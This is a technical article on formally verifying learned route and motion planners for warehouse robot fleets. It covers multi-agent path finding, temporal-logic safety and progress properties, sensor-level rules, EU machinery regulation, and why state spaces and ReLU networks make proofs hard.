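# Formal verification of learned planners for warehouse robots and robot navigation: scale, uncertainty and changed conditions

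## What warehouse planners decide and what it means to verify one

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a system, as a model describes it, meets a stated requirement in every case the model allows. Engineers have long used it on computer chips, railway signalling and flight software, but applying it to learned planners is newer. A learned planner is software that decides where robots go and takes some or all of those decisions from a trained neural network, a large mathematical function whose numerical weights come from data rather than from a programmer. Nobody can confirm that such a function is safe by reading it line by line, which makes a proof useful but also hard to obtain.

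The large robot fleets are in warehouses. Amazon had deployed a million robots across more than 300 facilities by July 2025, according to The Robot Report's *Amazon launches new AI foundation model, deploys 1 millionth robot* (2025).

### The layers of a robotic warehouse

*DEEPFLEET* (Agaskar, Siva et al., 2025) describes two kinds of floor in Amazon's buildings. On a storage floor, a robot drives under a shelf unit, lifts it and carries it to a workstation for picking or restocking. On a sortation floor, a robot collects one package at a pickup station and ejects it at the chute for its destination. Both kinds of trip involve four layers of control.

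Order assignment matches jobs to robots. A dispatching program usually does this by comparing travel costs, but some warehouses have begun to use neural networks as well. *Amazon using large language models to manage robot fleets* (Durham, 2025) reports that Amazon's DeepFleet models already help to assign tasks.

Fleet routing gives each robot a path so that no two robots are in the same place at the same time. Some networks in this layer only guide a conventional route-finding program, while others choose every robot's next step directly. Agaskar and colleagues cite a network of the second kind, trained by imitating another planner, that coordinates up to 10,000 simulated robots.

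Local motion planning turns the path into wheel speeds. A robot that follows markers on a fenced floor needs to do little more than drive, turn and brake on command. A robot that shares its floor with people also has to steer around obstacles that aren't on the map, and researchers train neural networks to do this by computing speeds from laser readings.

The emergency stop operates below all of these decisions. Typically, a safety-rated laser scanner monitors a zone around the robot and cuts the drive when anything enters it, regardless of the planner's commands. Designers usually keep neural networks out of this layer so that its correctness depends on a few simple parts. The planner's errors can still cause harm, because a robot needs distance to brake and becomes an obstacle for the others once it stops.

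Product announcements seldom separate these layers. Amazon's next Proteus robot, due in Europe in the first half of 2027, will accept a conversational request and work out the priority, route and timing, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026). Those decisions span at least two layers, and a verifier would need to know which of them a network makes.

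### Multi-agent path finding and a small example

Computer scientists study the routing layer as multi-agent path finding (MAPF). The input is a graph, with a set of places *V* and a set of permitted moves *E* between neighbouring places, and *n* robots, each with a start and a goal. At each time step, every robot moves to a neighbouring place or waits. Two robots collide if they move to the same place or traverse the same edge at the same step, as when two neighbours try to swap places. A solution is a set of paths, one per robot, that brings all of them to their goals without a collision. The usual aim is to keep the total number of actions small.

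A warehouse never reaches such a final state. *Scaling Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding to More Realistic Settings* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore studies the lifelong form, in which an outside task assigner gives a robot a new goal as soon as it reaches the old one. Success then means high throughput, the average number of goals the fleet reaches per step.

Finding the best MAPF solution is NP-hard, and in practice exact methods slow down drastically as the fleet grows, so planners for large fleets accept solutions that may not be optimal. In *Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Large-Scale Warehouses*, Li, Tinka and colleagues (2020) resolved collisions only within a window of the next several steps and replanned as the robots advanced. This let them route up to 1,000 simulated robots, filling 38.9 percent of the map's empty cells.

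The running example is the smallest map of the League of Robot Runners, a planning competition that Amazon Robotics sponsors. It is a grid of 32 by 32 cells, with 819 free and 205 blocked by randomly scattered obstacles, whereas a real warehouse has aisles. The competition's warehouse map is much larger, with 38,586 free cells and 8,000 robots. A robot faces north, east, south or west. In each step it can drive forward one cell, turn 90 degrees either way or wait, and the planner has one second to choose actions for the whole fleet.

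A single robot can occupy any of 819 cells and face in any of four directions, which gives it 3,276 possible configurations. *Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Eder, Emmanouil and colleagues, 2026) uses the same figure for this map. With 100 robots, about one free cell in eight holds a robot. The joint state lists every robot's position, heading and goal at one moment, and there are far too many possible joint states to check one by one. Jiang and colleagues' planner, which won the 2023 competition, reached 3.2 goals per step in this setting, so each robot received a new goal about every 31 steps.

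### Networks that predict, advise and command

What a verifier has to prove depends on whether the network outputs a forecast, a suggestion that a conventional planner works from, or the motion itself.

Amazon's DeepFleet, announced in June 2025 and described in a research paper that August, is a set of forecasting models. Agaskar and colleagues trained four networks of different design on records of real robots' positions, headings, goals and loads. They then tested how well each network forecast the robots' movements 60 seconds ahead, using seven days of data from seven warehouse floors that they had kept out of training.

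| Model | Parameters | How it represents the floor | Position error | Congestion error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | 97 million | each robot's nearest robots, objects and markers | 8.68 m | 3.4% |
| Robot-floor | 840 million | each robot's history plus the whole floor | 16.11 m | 9.6% |
| Image-floor | 900 million | the whole floor as an image | 25.02 m | 186.6% |
| Graph-floor | 13 million | the floor as a graph of linked places | 10.75 m | 14.2% |

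The position error is the average distance between the true and forecast paths after they are aligned in time for the best match. The congestion error is the relative error in the forecast share of time that robots lose by getting in each other's way. Even the best model's positions are off by almost nine metres, which is too inaccurate for keeping two robots apart, but a congestion error of 3.4 percent is low enough to be useful for anticipating how much a floor will clog. The largest networks did worst on position, although the comparison is rough because the four models differed so much in size and training data.

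A separate rule keeps robots in the forecast from driving through one another. In the robot-centric version, the network proposes each robot's next action, and a short fixed program then applies the proposals one robot at a time. A robot waits if another has already reserved the place it needs, so the orderly traffic in the forecast is partly due to this program.

DeepFleet may already influence routing as well as make forecasts, although the paper suggests that it only forecasts. Agaskar and colleagues list adaptive routing and proactive rescheduling among its intended uses, and describe downstream applications as still under development. Durham, who helped lead the research, wrote in the same week that the models already help to route robots around potential congestion and make the fleet 10 percent more efficient. The paper's experiments measure only forecasting error, so the 10 percent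 figure is supported only by the company's statement. A forecast can cause harm only if a router acts on it, so the useful property to prove is that the router keeps robots apart for every forecast it could receive, however unrealistic.

*Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adds a network from MIT and Symbotic, a warehouse automation company, to prioritised planning, a method from 1987. The network clearly has an advisory role. Prioritised planning puts the robots in an order and finds a path for the first as if there were no others. It then finds a path for the second that treats the first as a moving obstacle, and so on down the list. This is fast, but a hundred robots have about 10<sup>158</sup> possible orders, and if the order is bad, a robot at the entrance to a narrow aisle can trap the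 robots behind it.

Every five steps, the network receives each robot's shortest path to its coming goals and proposes five complete rankings of the robots, building each ranking one robot at a time. The conventional planner tries all five over a window of 20 steps and keeps the one with the best score, with a heavy penalty for each robot left without a feasible path. If the chosen ranking still leaves some robots without a feasible path, a repair routine inserts waits until no robots collide. The network learned to rank robots through reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error in a simulated warehouse, with penalties for remaining distance, stalled robots and rankings that fail.

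Throughput was 25 percent higher on average than with the same planner using random orders. Tech Briefs overstates this result by presenting it as a gain over other methods in general. With 100 robots, the gain over the best rival was about 8 percent on an Amazon-style map and 10 percent on a Symbotic-style one. With 80 robots on the Symbotic-style map, a conventional search method did better, completing 20.8 tasks per robot to the learned system's 18.4. Modest gains may still be useful. Zheng told Tech Briefs that even 2 or 3 percent matters in a giant warehouse. All of these results come from simulation.

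With 100 robots on the Symbotic-style map, the chosen ranking left the initial plan infeasible in 84 percent of planning steps. The repair routine prevented collisions in those steps. Zheng and colleagues state that this routine guarantees a collision-free schedule within the window, but not that any robot reaches its destination. A proof about collisions can therefore focus on a short conventional routine and hold for any ranking, while a proof that every order reaches its destination must also account for the rankings.

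Some networks turn laser readings directly into motion commands. A laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest surface in each of many directions. The network takes those distances, usually with the direction and distance of the goal, and returns a forward speed and a turning rate several times a second. If it returns full speed with a wall one metre ahead, only the emergency stop can prevent a collision. The proof therefore has to analyse the network's own arithmetic. It might have to show, for instance, that the forward speed is zero for every reading with an obstacle closer than some distance ahead. The inputs are continuous quantities, so checking them one by one can't cover every case.

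### What a proof consists of

Every verification needs a system, an environment model and a property, and if it succeeds, it produces a proof or a counterexample. In the running example, the system is the planner. The environment model describes everything else, including the map, how robots move and how goals arrive. The property might be that no two robots ever collide.

In symbols, let *s* be the joint state and π(*s*) the actions that the planner chooses in it. Let *e* stand for whatever the environment contributes during a step, such as a new goal or a delay. The environment model then supplies a set of permitted values for *e* and a rule *F* for the next state:

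*s′* = *F*(*s*, π(*s*), *e*)

Verifying that the planner avoids collisions means showing that no run of this rule, from any permitted starting state and under any permitted sequence of *e*, ever reaches a collision. The planner and its environment affect each other at every step, which engineers call a closed loop, so a fact about a single decision of the network is only part of the proof.

A proof can cover every joint state without listing any. Suppose all robots start in different cells, and a robot may enter a cell only if the cell is empty at the start of the step and no other robot has reserved it. Then any two robots are still in different cells after one step. If neither moved, their cells are unchanged. If only one moved, it entered an empty cell, which cannot be the other's. If both moved, they entered different cells because they had reserved different cells. They cannot swap cells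 either, because each would have to enter an occupied cell. The same argument applies to every later step, whatever moves a network proposes.

The same rule fails a different property, that every order eventually arrives. Suppose four robots fill a square of four cells, each facing the next around the square, and the planner proposes "forward" to all of them at every step. Every target cell is occupied, so all four robots wait forever and their orders never arrive. This is a counterexample, a concrete situation in which the property is false. Zheng and colleagues give a ring of this kind as a case where their repair routine may stall, though they found such deadlocks uncommon in their experiments.

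Testing means running the system on some cases and checking what happens. Eder and colleagues tested one routing program and proved properties of another. AI coding agents wrote both programs, but neither runs a neural network in operation, so neither is a learned planner. On the running example's map with 100 robots, the first program completed an average of 737 tasks per trial over eight trials of 600 steps each. Those trials passed through at most about 4,800 joint states. For the second program, which they built for industrial warehouses, they proved that under stated assumptions it never causes a collision, and that it completes every accepted goal in finite time unless the dispatcher withdraws or replaces the goal.

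The theorem covers runs of any length, which no number of trials could do. But "finite" sets no deadline, so the guarantee is weaker than a warehouse manager might assume. The same program's 58.9 percent throughput advantage over a proprietary planner was measured in simulation and has not been proved. Tests can measure typical performance, and tests on real machines can also reveal causes of failure that nobody thought to model.

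A proof applies only to the model. The argument above relies on a robot crossing from one cell to the next within a single step. A real robot with a slipping wheel can stall halfway and occupy both cells, while the planner's records show one of them as empty. The argument is still valid, but its conclusion may not hold in that warehouse because the robot did not finish crossing in one step.

Small modelling choices can greatly change a planner's throughput. Jiang and colleagues compared their planner with PIBT, a fast rule-based method, on four crowded maps. When robots had to turn before changing direction, their planner did no better than PIBT on any map unless it had extra traffic guidance. When robots could move in all four directions without turning, its throughput was more than 180 percent higher than PIBT's on three of the maps. A proof that leaves out turning therefore offers little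 assurance about robots that have to turn.

### Conditions that change

Conditions on a working warehouse floor change. New goals arrive constantly and unevenly, and Agaskar and colleagues note that congestion on sortation floors can build up when demand for certain drop-off points spikes. Jiang and colleagues note that research on lifelong MAPF usually draws tasks evenly from the map and often overlooks changes in the layout or the number of robots. A dropped package can block an aisle. Robots also accelerate, brake and run late, so two paths that are safe on schedule can conflict when one robot falls behind.

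People are harder to model than any of this, because no planner assigns their routes. Modeling them is likely to matter more as robots work in more of the warehouse. BNN Bloomberg reports that the current Proteus robot works only in dock areas, at 25 sites in the United States, and that the next version can operate across warehouse floors.

A learned planner also depends on its training distribution, meaning the situations it was trained on and how often each occurred. The MIT and Symbotic network was trained on fixed maps with 80, 100 or 120 robots, all moving in perfect time. Zheng and colleagues tested one version, without retraining, on four altered layouts, which had shorter aisles, longer aisles, swapped inbound and outbound docks, or interleaved docks. It still beat random orders on each. But the network stores a learned entry for every location on the map, so it must be retrained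 for a map of a different size. The researchers leave random delays to future work.

Training weights each situation by how often it occurs, so a network can do well on average while mishandling a head-on meeting in a dead end that occurred only twice in training. A proof has to cover that meeting as fully as ordinary traffic, provided the model includes it. If a shelf falls in the 32 by 32 warehouse and blocks four cells, leaving 815 free, the network may never have trained on anything similar, and the theorem may have assumed a map with 819 free cells. Someone has to check both before the robots move again.

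## Stating the property and its assumptions

Verification requires statements that are definitely true or false of any given run, where a run is the sequence of joint states that the warehouse passes through. "The robots are safe and keep working" is too vague to prove. It doesn't specify whether a robot is unsafe if a person walks into it while it is parked, or whether the fleet is working if four of its 100 robots are stuck.

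### Four properties in temporal logic

The usual notation is linear temporal logic (LTL), which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli brought to program verification in 1977. It starts from simple yes-or-no facts about a single state, such as "robot 7 is in cell 12". The ordinary connectives combine these facts: ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". Three further operators refer to the rest of the run:

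- □*p*, "always *p*": *p* is true now and at every later step.
- ◇*p*, "eventually *p*": *p* is true now or at some later step.
- ○*p*, "next *p*": *p* is true at the next step.

Operators can also be nested. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must keep returning to two offices. The formula for each office is □◇*office*, "always eventually in the office", which means that the robot will always visit that office again.

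For the 32 by 32 warehouse with 100 robots, the vague request becomes four properties:

| Property | In words | In temporal logic |
|---|---|---|
| No collision | No two robots share a cell or swap cells | □¬(at(*i*,*u*) ∧ at(*j*,*u*)) and □¬(at(*i*,*u*) ∧ at(*j*,*v*) ∧ ○(at(*i*,*v*) ∧ at(*j*,*u*))) |
| No contact | No robot is moving while it touches a person or a fixed obstacle | □(touch(*i*) ⇒ stopped(*i*)) |
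| No deadlock | No robot that is away from its goal stays in one cell forever | □(away(*i*) ⇒ ◇moved(*i*)) |
| Delivery | Every accepted order is completed | □(goal(*i*,*g*) ⇒ ◇at(*i*,*g*)) |

Here *i* and *j* are any two different robots, *u* and *v* are any two different cells, and *g* is any cell. The fact at(*i*,*u*) means that robot *i* is in cell *u*, and moved(*i*) means that robot *i* has just entered a new cell. Each formula must be true for every choice of robots and cells. With 100 robots, which form 4,950 pairs, and 819 cells, the ban on sharing a cell alone amounts to about four million statements. A general argument, like the one about reserved cells in the previous section, covers them all at once.

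Wording each formula involves a choice. The no-contact formula allows contact between a robot and a person if the robot has stopped, since no planner can prevent someone from walking into a stopped robot. The competition's grid has no people in it, so the formula only requires robots to stay out of the 205 blocked cells. Someone has to add people to the model before the formula can address human safety.

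The deadlock formula in the table applies to each robot separately and doesn't count turning on the spot as movement. The formula □◇(*some robot moves*) would be too weak, because the ring of four waiting robots satisfies it as long as any other robot keeps moving. A robot that shuttles between the same two cells forever still satisfies the table's formula, and only the delivery property rules that out.

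Delivery implies the absence of deadlock, because a robot can't reach a goal elsewhere without leaving its cell. It is still useful to state the two separately, because deadlock is often easier to analyse and a counterexample shows which robots are blocking each other. The delivery formula treats an order as accepted only once a robot has it as a goal, so a warehouse that queues orders first would need another formula requiring that no order waits in the queue forever.

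Avoiding collisions and contact are safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. A recording that ends at the crash is enough to show that one has failed. Avoiding deadlock and completing deliveries are progress properties, which require that something good eventually happens. No finite recording can refute them, because the robot might still move after the recording ends. In a model with finitely many states, the counterexample is a loop that the system can repeat forever with an order still open.

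"Eventually" sets no deadline. Signal temporal logic, an extension of LTL for measured quantities and continuous time, adds a time window to each operator. In the running example each robot received a new goal about every 31 steps, so a manager might allow ten times as long and require □(goal(*i*,*g*) ⇒ ◇<sub>[0,310]</sub> at(*i*,*g*)). Delivery is then a safety property, because a recording of 310 steps can refute it. The version with a deadline is also a stronger claim and usually harder to prove.

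### The fleet that never moves

If the robots start in different cells and the planner outputs "wait" at every step, no two robots ever share or swap cells, so the no-collision property holds. The no-contact property also holds because every robot is always stopped. The delivery property fails if any robot's goal is different from its starting cell. A claim that a planner has been "verified safe" may therefore be correct but worthless if nobody has also proved a progress property.

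Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2020), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification*, trained networks to steer a small wheeled robot to a target and scored them on hand-written safety rules. Each rule covered a set of inputs, and the score was the share of those inputs for which the network obeyed the rule. Scores were high early in training, when the networks had learned almost nothing, because the robots mostly stood still or stayed near their starting points. Much later, the safety score fell while the success rate remained high. The robots had begun to take shorter paths that passed closer to obstacles.

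### True positions and sensor readings

All four properties concern the actual positions of robots and people. A network that steers a robot receives only sensor readings, so researchers often verify a rule about those readings instead. The rule has a precondition on the network's inputs and a postcondition on its output, and the verifier searches for an input that satisfies the precondition but produces an output that violates the postcondition.

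Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, give a typical example. Their network receives 11 laser distances, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the distance and direction of the target. If the front reading is 0.05 or less, the network must not choose "forward", whatever the other ten readings and wherever the target is:

*x*<sub>front</sub> ∈ [0, 0.05] ⇒ *action* ≠ *forward*

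The rule uses 0.05 because that was the smallest distance at which the robot could still turn away at full speed. The rule needs no temporal operator and no model of the warehouse, so a verifier can check it on the network alone.

Getting from readings to true distances takes further assumptions. Let *d* be the true distance to a stationary obstacle straight ahead, *r* the reading and *θ* the threshold. Suppose that the reading never exceeds the true distance by more than *ε*, and that every command other than "forward" brakes the robot. The robot then drives forward only when *r* > *θ*, which means that *d* > *θ* − *ε*. If it needs a distance *D* to stop, including the distance it covers before its next decision, it stops in time whenever

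*θ* − *ε* ≥ *D*

With a threshold of 1 metre and a stopping distance of 0.8 metres, the argument holds for reading errors of up to 0.2 metres. A glass door that the laser passes through can cause a far larger error. In that case, the robot drives into the door even though the rule about readings is still proved.

Hand-written rules also miss cases. The network that Corsi and colleagues studied in 2020 received 19 distance readings spread over 180 degrees, so neighbouring beams were 10 degrees apart. One metre from the robot, the gap between beams is about 17 centimetres, wide enough for a person's ankle. A rule about short readings doesn't apply if no beam hits the obstacle.

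Rules can also conflict. One rule was to turn right if an obstacle was close on the left and another was in front. Its mirror image was to turn left if an obstacle was close on the right and another was in front. In a dead end with obstacles on all three sides, no network can obey both rules as worded. Whoever writes the rules has to exclude that case or specify what the robot should do there.

A rule about sensor readings can also be stricter than the warehouse requires, because it covers every combination of values within its ranges, including some that no real room could produce. Corsi and colleagues warn that their score is not the probability of a violation in operation, because some inputs occur far more often than others.

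Violations can still be harmful. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) examined the five best of more than 250 networks trained on a simple navigation task. None of the five collided in 100 random trials, but a verifier found unsafe inputs for every one. In a further experiment, the same five collided at rates between 0.21 and 0.62 percent.

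Marchesini and colleagues use "task-level properties" to mean rules that link readings to actions using knowledge of the task. Rules of this form existed before 2023, but that year they became part of training, and training could add new ones.

Normally, a network in training receives a penalty only when the robot collides, so the robot has to collide often for the network to learn. In the new method, the training program checks whether the robot's current readings fall under any rule. If they do, it samples other readings that the same rule covers, runs the network on them, and sets the penalty according to how often the network picks the forbidden action. With 100 samples, this took about 0.05 seconds, while a formal verifier took more than two and a half minutes. The average error was 0.69 percent.

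After each collision, the method also adds a rule that forbids the action the robot took whenever its readings are within a fixed distance of those it had at the time. These added rules turned out to be necessary because, on average, fewer than one hand-written rule applied to an unsafe state, so some unsafe states had none.

In a test scene that the networks had not trained on, the new method reached an average of 7.7 goals with a collision cost of 17.9. Training with an ordinary collision penalty gave 6.4 goals and a cost of 25.5, while training with no penalty gave 10 goals and a cost of 52. The new method was therefore the safest of the three, but it reached fewer goals than training with no penalty.

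A formal verifier still found violations in the finished networks, and Marchesini and colleagues do not claim to guarantee that the networks obey the rules everywhere. The added rules cover only situations similar to collisions that happened in the simulator. Each rule forbids a single action, so hand-written rules are still necessary where several actions are unsafe at once. A longer list of rules is better evidence for a verification claim than a short one, but it is not equivalent to the no-contact property.

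### Listing the assumptions

A provable statement usually has the form *A* ⇒ *G*, meaning that if the assumptions *A* are true of a run, so is the guarantee *G*. Delivery guarantees need assumptions because if a person stands in a narrow aisle forever, no planner can both avoid the person and deliver an order to the far end. A reasonable statement to prove is that every order arrives if each blocked cell eventually becomes free again.

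If no run can satisfy the assumptions, *A* ⇒ *G* is true of every planner, including one that drives robots into walls. A simple precaution is to produce at least one ordinary run, with robots moving and orders arriving, that meets every assumption.

For each assumption, a verifier should record what is assumed, who guarantees it, and how anyone would notice a breach. For the running example, a list might begin like this:

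| What is assumed | Who guarantees it | How a breach would be noticed | Needed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| All robots start in different cells | Staff who start or restart the fleet | Position reports checked before motors are enabled | No collision |
| A robot finishes crossing into the next cell within one step | Robot manufacturer and maintenance team | Position at the end of the step differs from the plan | No collision |
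| A robot's reported cell is its true cell | Supplier of the positioning system | A floor marker is not the one expected | No collision, delivery |
| The map of free and blocked cells is correct | Site operator | A robot's scanner detects an object in a cell marked free | No contact, delivery |
| A laser reading exceeds the true distance by at most *ε* | Scanner manufacturer | Regular test against a target at a known distance | No contact |
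| Nobody enters the robot area while robots are moving | Site operator, with a fence and gate switch | The gate switch opens | No contact |
| Every blocked cell becomes free again | Floor staff | A timer on each blocked cell | No deadlock, delivery |
| The dispatcher doesn't withdraw or change a goal | Supplier of the warehouse software | Comparison of dispatch and delivery logs | Delivery |

The assumption that a blocked cell "becomes free again" sets no deadline, so nobody could ever observe a breach. The timer is useful only if the assumption has a limit, such as ten minutes, and the proof must then use that limit. If nobody can name a guarantor or a way to notice a breach, the proof depends on something people merely hope is true. Anyone relying on the collision proof by Eder and colleagues would need to check its assumptions in the same way.

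### What safety rules require

The technical standards that matter most for warehouse robots are mainly about keeping people from harm. ISO 3691-4, the international standard for driverless industrial trucks, covers both the vehicle and the preparation of the site, including zones where people have too little room to get out of the way. The first part of ANSI/RIA R15.08, an American standard for industrial mobile robots, is for the robot's manufacturer, and the second is for the integrator who builds an installation from the robots.

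ISO 13849 grades the reliability of a safety function, such as stopping when a person is near, by performance level, from *a* (lowest) to *e* (highest). ISO 3691-4 requires level *d* for detecting people. At that level, the average probability of a dangerous failure is between one in ten million and one in a million per hour. A hundred robots running around the clock accumulate 876,000 hours a year, so at the weak end of level *d* the operator should expect nearly one dangerous failure a year across the fleet. After such a failure, the function would not work if needed, but someone is injured only if a person is in the way before anyone repairs it. A performance level specifies a failure rate, which is a different kind of claim from "always" in a temporal formula.

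In Europe the law behind these standards is about to change. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It doesn't require a mathematical proof, but some of its requirements for autonomous machines translate readily into temporal logic:

| Requirement | As a property |
|---|---|
| The machine does not act outside its defined task and movement space | □inside(*i*) |
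| Nothing prevents the machine from stopping after a stop command | □(command(*i*) ⇒ ◇<sub>[0,*T*]</sub> stopped(*i*)) |
| The machine can't operate while its supervisory function is inactive | □(¬supervised(*i*) ⇒ ¬operating(*i*)) |

The formula adds a time limit, *T*, because the legal text gives none and the formula would mean little without one. A fleet that never moves satisfies all three, which is reasonable for a law about health and safety, since late orders are a matter for the warehouse and its customers.

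Other requirements depend on a risk assessment. An autonomous mobile machine must work in an enclosed zone with protection around its edge, carry devices that detect people and obstacles, or do both if the risk assessment calls for it. The manufacturer must also assess risks from interactions between machines that work together, so evidence about each robot alone is probably not enough for a fleet.

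The strictest procedure applies to safety functions that use machine learning. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, an independent body must assess safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", as well as such systems when a manufacturer builds them into a machine. The Regulation's list of definitions doesn't include "self-evolving". A network that keeps learning in the warehouse clearly qualifies, but most learned planners have fixed weights after training, and it is less clear whether the phrase covers them. Intertek (2025), a testing company, interprets it as also covering behaviour learned during training. This isn't an official ruling, but it is the cautious reading for a manufacturer to plan around.

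A learned planner can fall outside the Machinery Regulation's definition of a safety component if another component performs the safety function. Part of the definition is that the machine can work without the component, and a robot can't do its job without a planner. Retraining the planner later doesn't automatically count as a "substantial modification". It counts only if the manufacturer had not planned the change, and the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk and makes certain new protective measures necessary.

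The European Union changed its rules for AI in machinery again in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took machinery out of the part of the AI Act whose detailed requirements for high-risk systems apply directly. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

The Omnibus also rewrote the AI Act's definition of a safety component, and it is unclear whether the new definition covers fleet planners. According to the introduction to the law, a system intended only for automation or performance optimisation doesn't fulfil a safety function, and most planners fit that description. But the definition also includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, and a planner could do that by sending two loaded robots into each other. A manufacturer might answer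 that the scanners would stop the robots first, but then the planner's legal status would depend on how good the scanners are.

Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that the change leaves protections for workers uncertain until 2028. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague, with no record to show the driver or a safety representative what went wrong. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, is less critical. It points out that the existing health and safety requirements remain fully in force, and that manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act in the meantime.

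Both sides are partly right about records. The European Union will require certain autonomous machines to record data on safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. But the record serves only to demonstrate compliance when a national authority asks for it, so the rule gives the driver in the example no right to see it.

### Why scanners and brakes carry human safety

Engineers can calculate a performance level for a certified scanner and brakes, which is one reason to keep neural networks out of the emergency stop. The calculation uses the failure rates of parts, the number of redundant channels and the share of faults that self-tests detect. A network's mistakes don't fit into this calculation because a network with fixed weights makes the same mistake every time the same input occurs, rather than failing at a measurable rate as a relay does when it wears out.

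The separation also simplifies the proof. If the scanner and brakes stop the robot in time no matter what the planner commands, the no-contact property doesn't depend on the planner. The operator can then retrain the network without repeating that part of the proof.

But a safety scanner doesn't remove every hazard. A scanner that sweeps a single plane near the floor can miss a load that sticks out above it. Someone who steps out from behind a shelf may already be within the robot's stopping distance. A robot that has stopped correctly can also block an escape route. KAN (2025), a German body for occupational safety and standardisation, cautions that safety scanners can't cover every conceivable situation a moving machine may meet. It questions whether driverless machines can be guaranteed to comply with the Machinery Regulation until a better technical solution exists.

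The scanner does not ensure delivery or prevent deadlock, and it can undermine the collision proof. An emergency stop halfway between two cells breaks the assumption that each crossing takes one step, as a slipping wheel does. The environment model therefore has to include emergency stops, even if the planner never causes one.

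## Estimating the size of the verification problem

A tool may fail to verify a learned planner because the fleet has too many joint states, the network is too hard to analyse, or the run has too many steps. Any one of these difficulties can make verification infeasible even when the other two are small, and each calls for a different kind of tool. It therefore helps to estimate all three before choosing a tool.

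### Counting joint states

In the running example, the first robot can occupy any of the 819 free cells, the second any of the remaining 818, and so on down to 720 cells for the hundredth. The number of possible placements is therefore

819 × 818 × … × 720 ≈ 10<sup>289</sup>

Each robot also faces one of four directions, which multiplies the count by 4<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>60</sup>. If any free cell can be a robot's goal, the goals multiply it by another 819<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>291</sup>. The table compares the full fleet with smaller groups on the same map.

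| What the state includes | 2 robots | 4 robots | 100 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | 669,942 | 4.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 10<sup>289</sup> |
| Positions and headings | 10.7 million | 1.1 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 10<sup>349</sup> |
| Positions, headings and goals | 7.2 trillion | 5.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>640</sup> |

A program that checks a million states per second would take 11 seconds to check every joint state of two robots with headings. Including their goals raises this to 83 days, which a hundred processors could cut to less than a day. Four robots with headings would take 3.6 years on one processor, even without goals. Faster computers hardly help with the full fleet, because adding a 101st robot would multiply the number of states by 2.4 million. Eder and colleagues describe how the League of Robot Runners uses the same map with up to 800 robots. With 800 robots, there are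 about 10<sup>4,827</sup> joint states.

If the planner treats all robots alike, states that differ only in the robots' labels can be counted as one. This divides the count for 100 robots by 100!, or about 10<sup>158</sup>, and still leaves 10<sup>482</sup>. Other details increase the count. For example, a planner that computes routes for the next 20 steps and then follows them for five must store those routes, so they are part of the state.

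Checking robots in pairs can miss collisions, even though a collision involves only two robots, because the planner may move a robot differently when others are nearby. For example, it might steer one robot out of the way of a second and into the path of a third, which can't happen in a model with two robots.

Pair checks also miss deadlocks among larger groups. In the ring of four waiting robots described earlier, removing any two lets the others move, so every pair passes the check. Four is the smallest such ring on a square grid, apart from two robots that meet head-on, because a closed loop there always has an even number of cells. Where lanes meet in a triangle, three robots can form a ring. Checking every group of four would catch the ring of four but miss a ring of six robots filling a two-by-three block of cells.

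Some planners avoid the joint state by giving each robot's network only a map of the cells around the robot. This makes the input much smaller, but there are still too many possible inputs to check one by one. An 11 by 11 window, in which each cell is either occupied or empty, has 2<sup>121</sup> possible patterns, or about 2.7 × 10<sup>36</sup>. A verifier can cover them all at once by letting each cell take any value between 0 and 1, although this also includes impossible inputs such as a half-occupied cell. The difficulty then comes from the network's arithmetic rather than the number of patterns.

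### Why ReLU networks are hard to verify

Most networks in verification research consist of ReLU units. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, then outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Over a given range of inputs, some units are always positive and some are always zero. The rest can be either, and a verifier may have to consider both cases for each of these undecided units. A network with *n* undecided units has up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations of cases. The network is a linear formula within any one combination, which a computer can check quickly, but a small network with 128 undecided units has up to 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> combinations.

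No known method can quickly verify every neural network. The problem is NP-complete, as Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues note in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026). NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". Here the question is whether a counterexample exists, and checking a proposed one takes a single run of the network. "Complete" means that a computer can efficiently translate every other problem in NP into this one, so a fast method for all networks would also quickly solve thousands of other problems for which no fast method is known.

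One of these is 3-SAT. The input is a list of clauses such as "*a* or not *b* or *c*", and the question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a set of test networks that encode such lists, with one hidden unit for each clause and two for each variable. A network of that size can work as follows. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The unit for the clause above computes

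ReLU(*b* − *a* − *c*)

which is 1 if *a* and *c* are false and *b* is true, and 0 for the other seven combinations. It therefore signals a broken clause. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of all these signals, so it reaches 1 only if no clause is broken.

The inputs could still cheat by taking values between 0 and 1. For each variable, two more units compute

ReLU(*a*) − 2 ReLU(*a* − ½)

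which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The second output adds these up. Asking whether any input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0 is then the same as asking whether the clauses have a solution.

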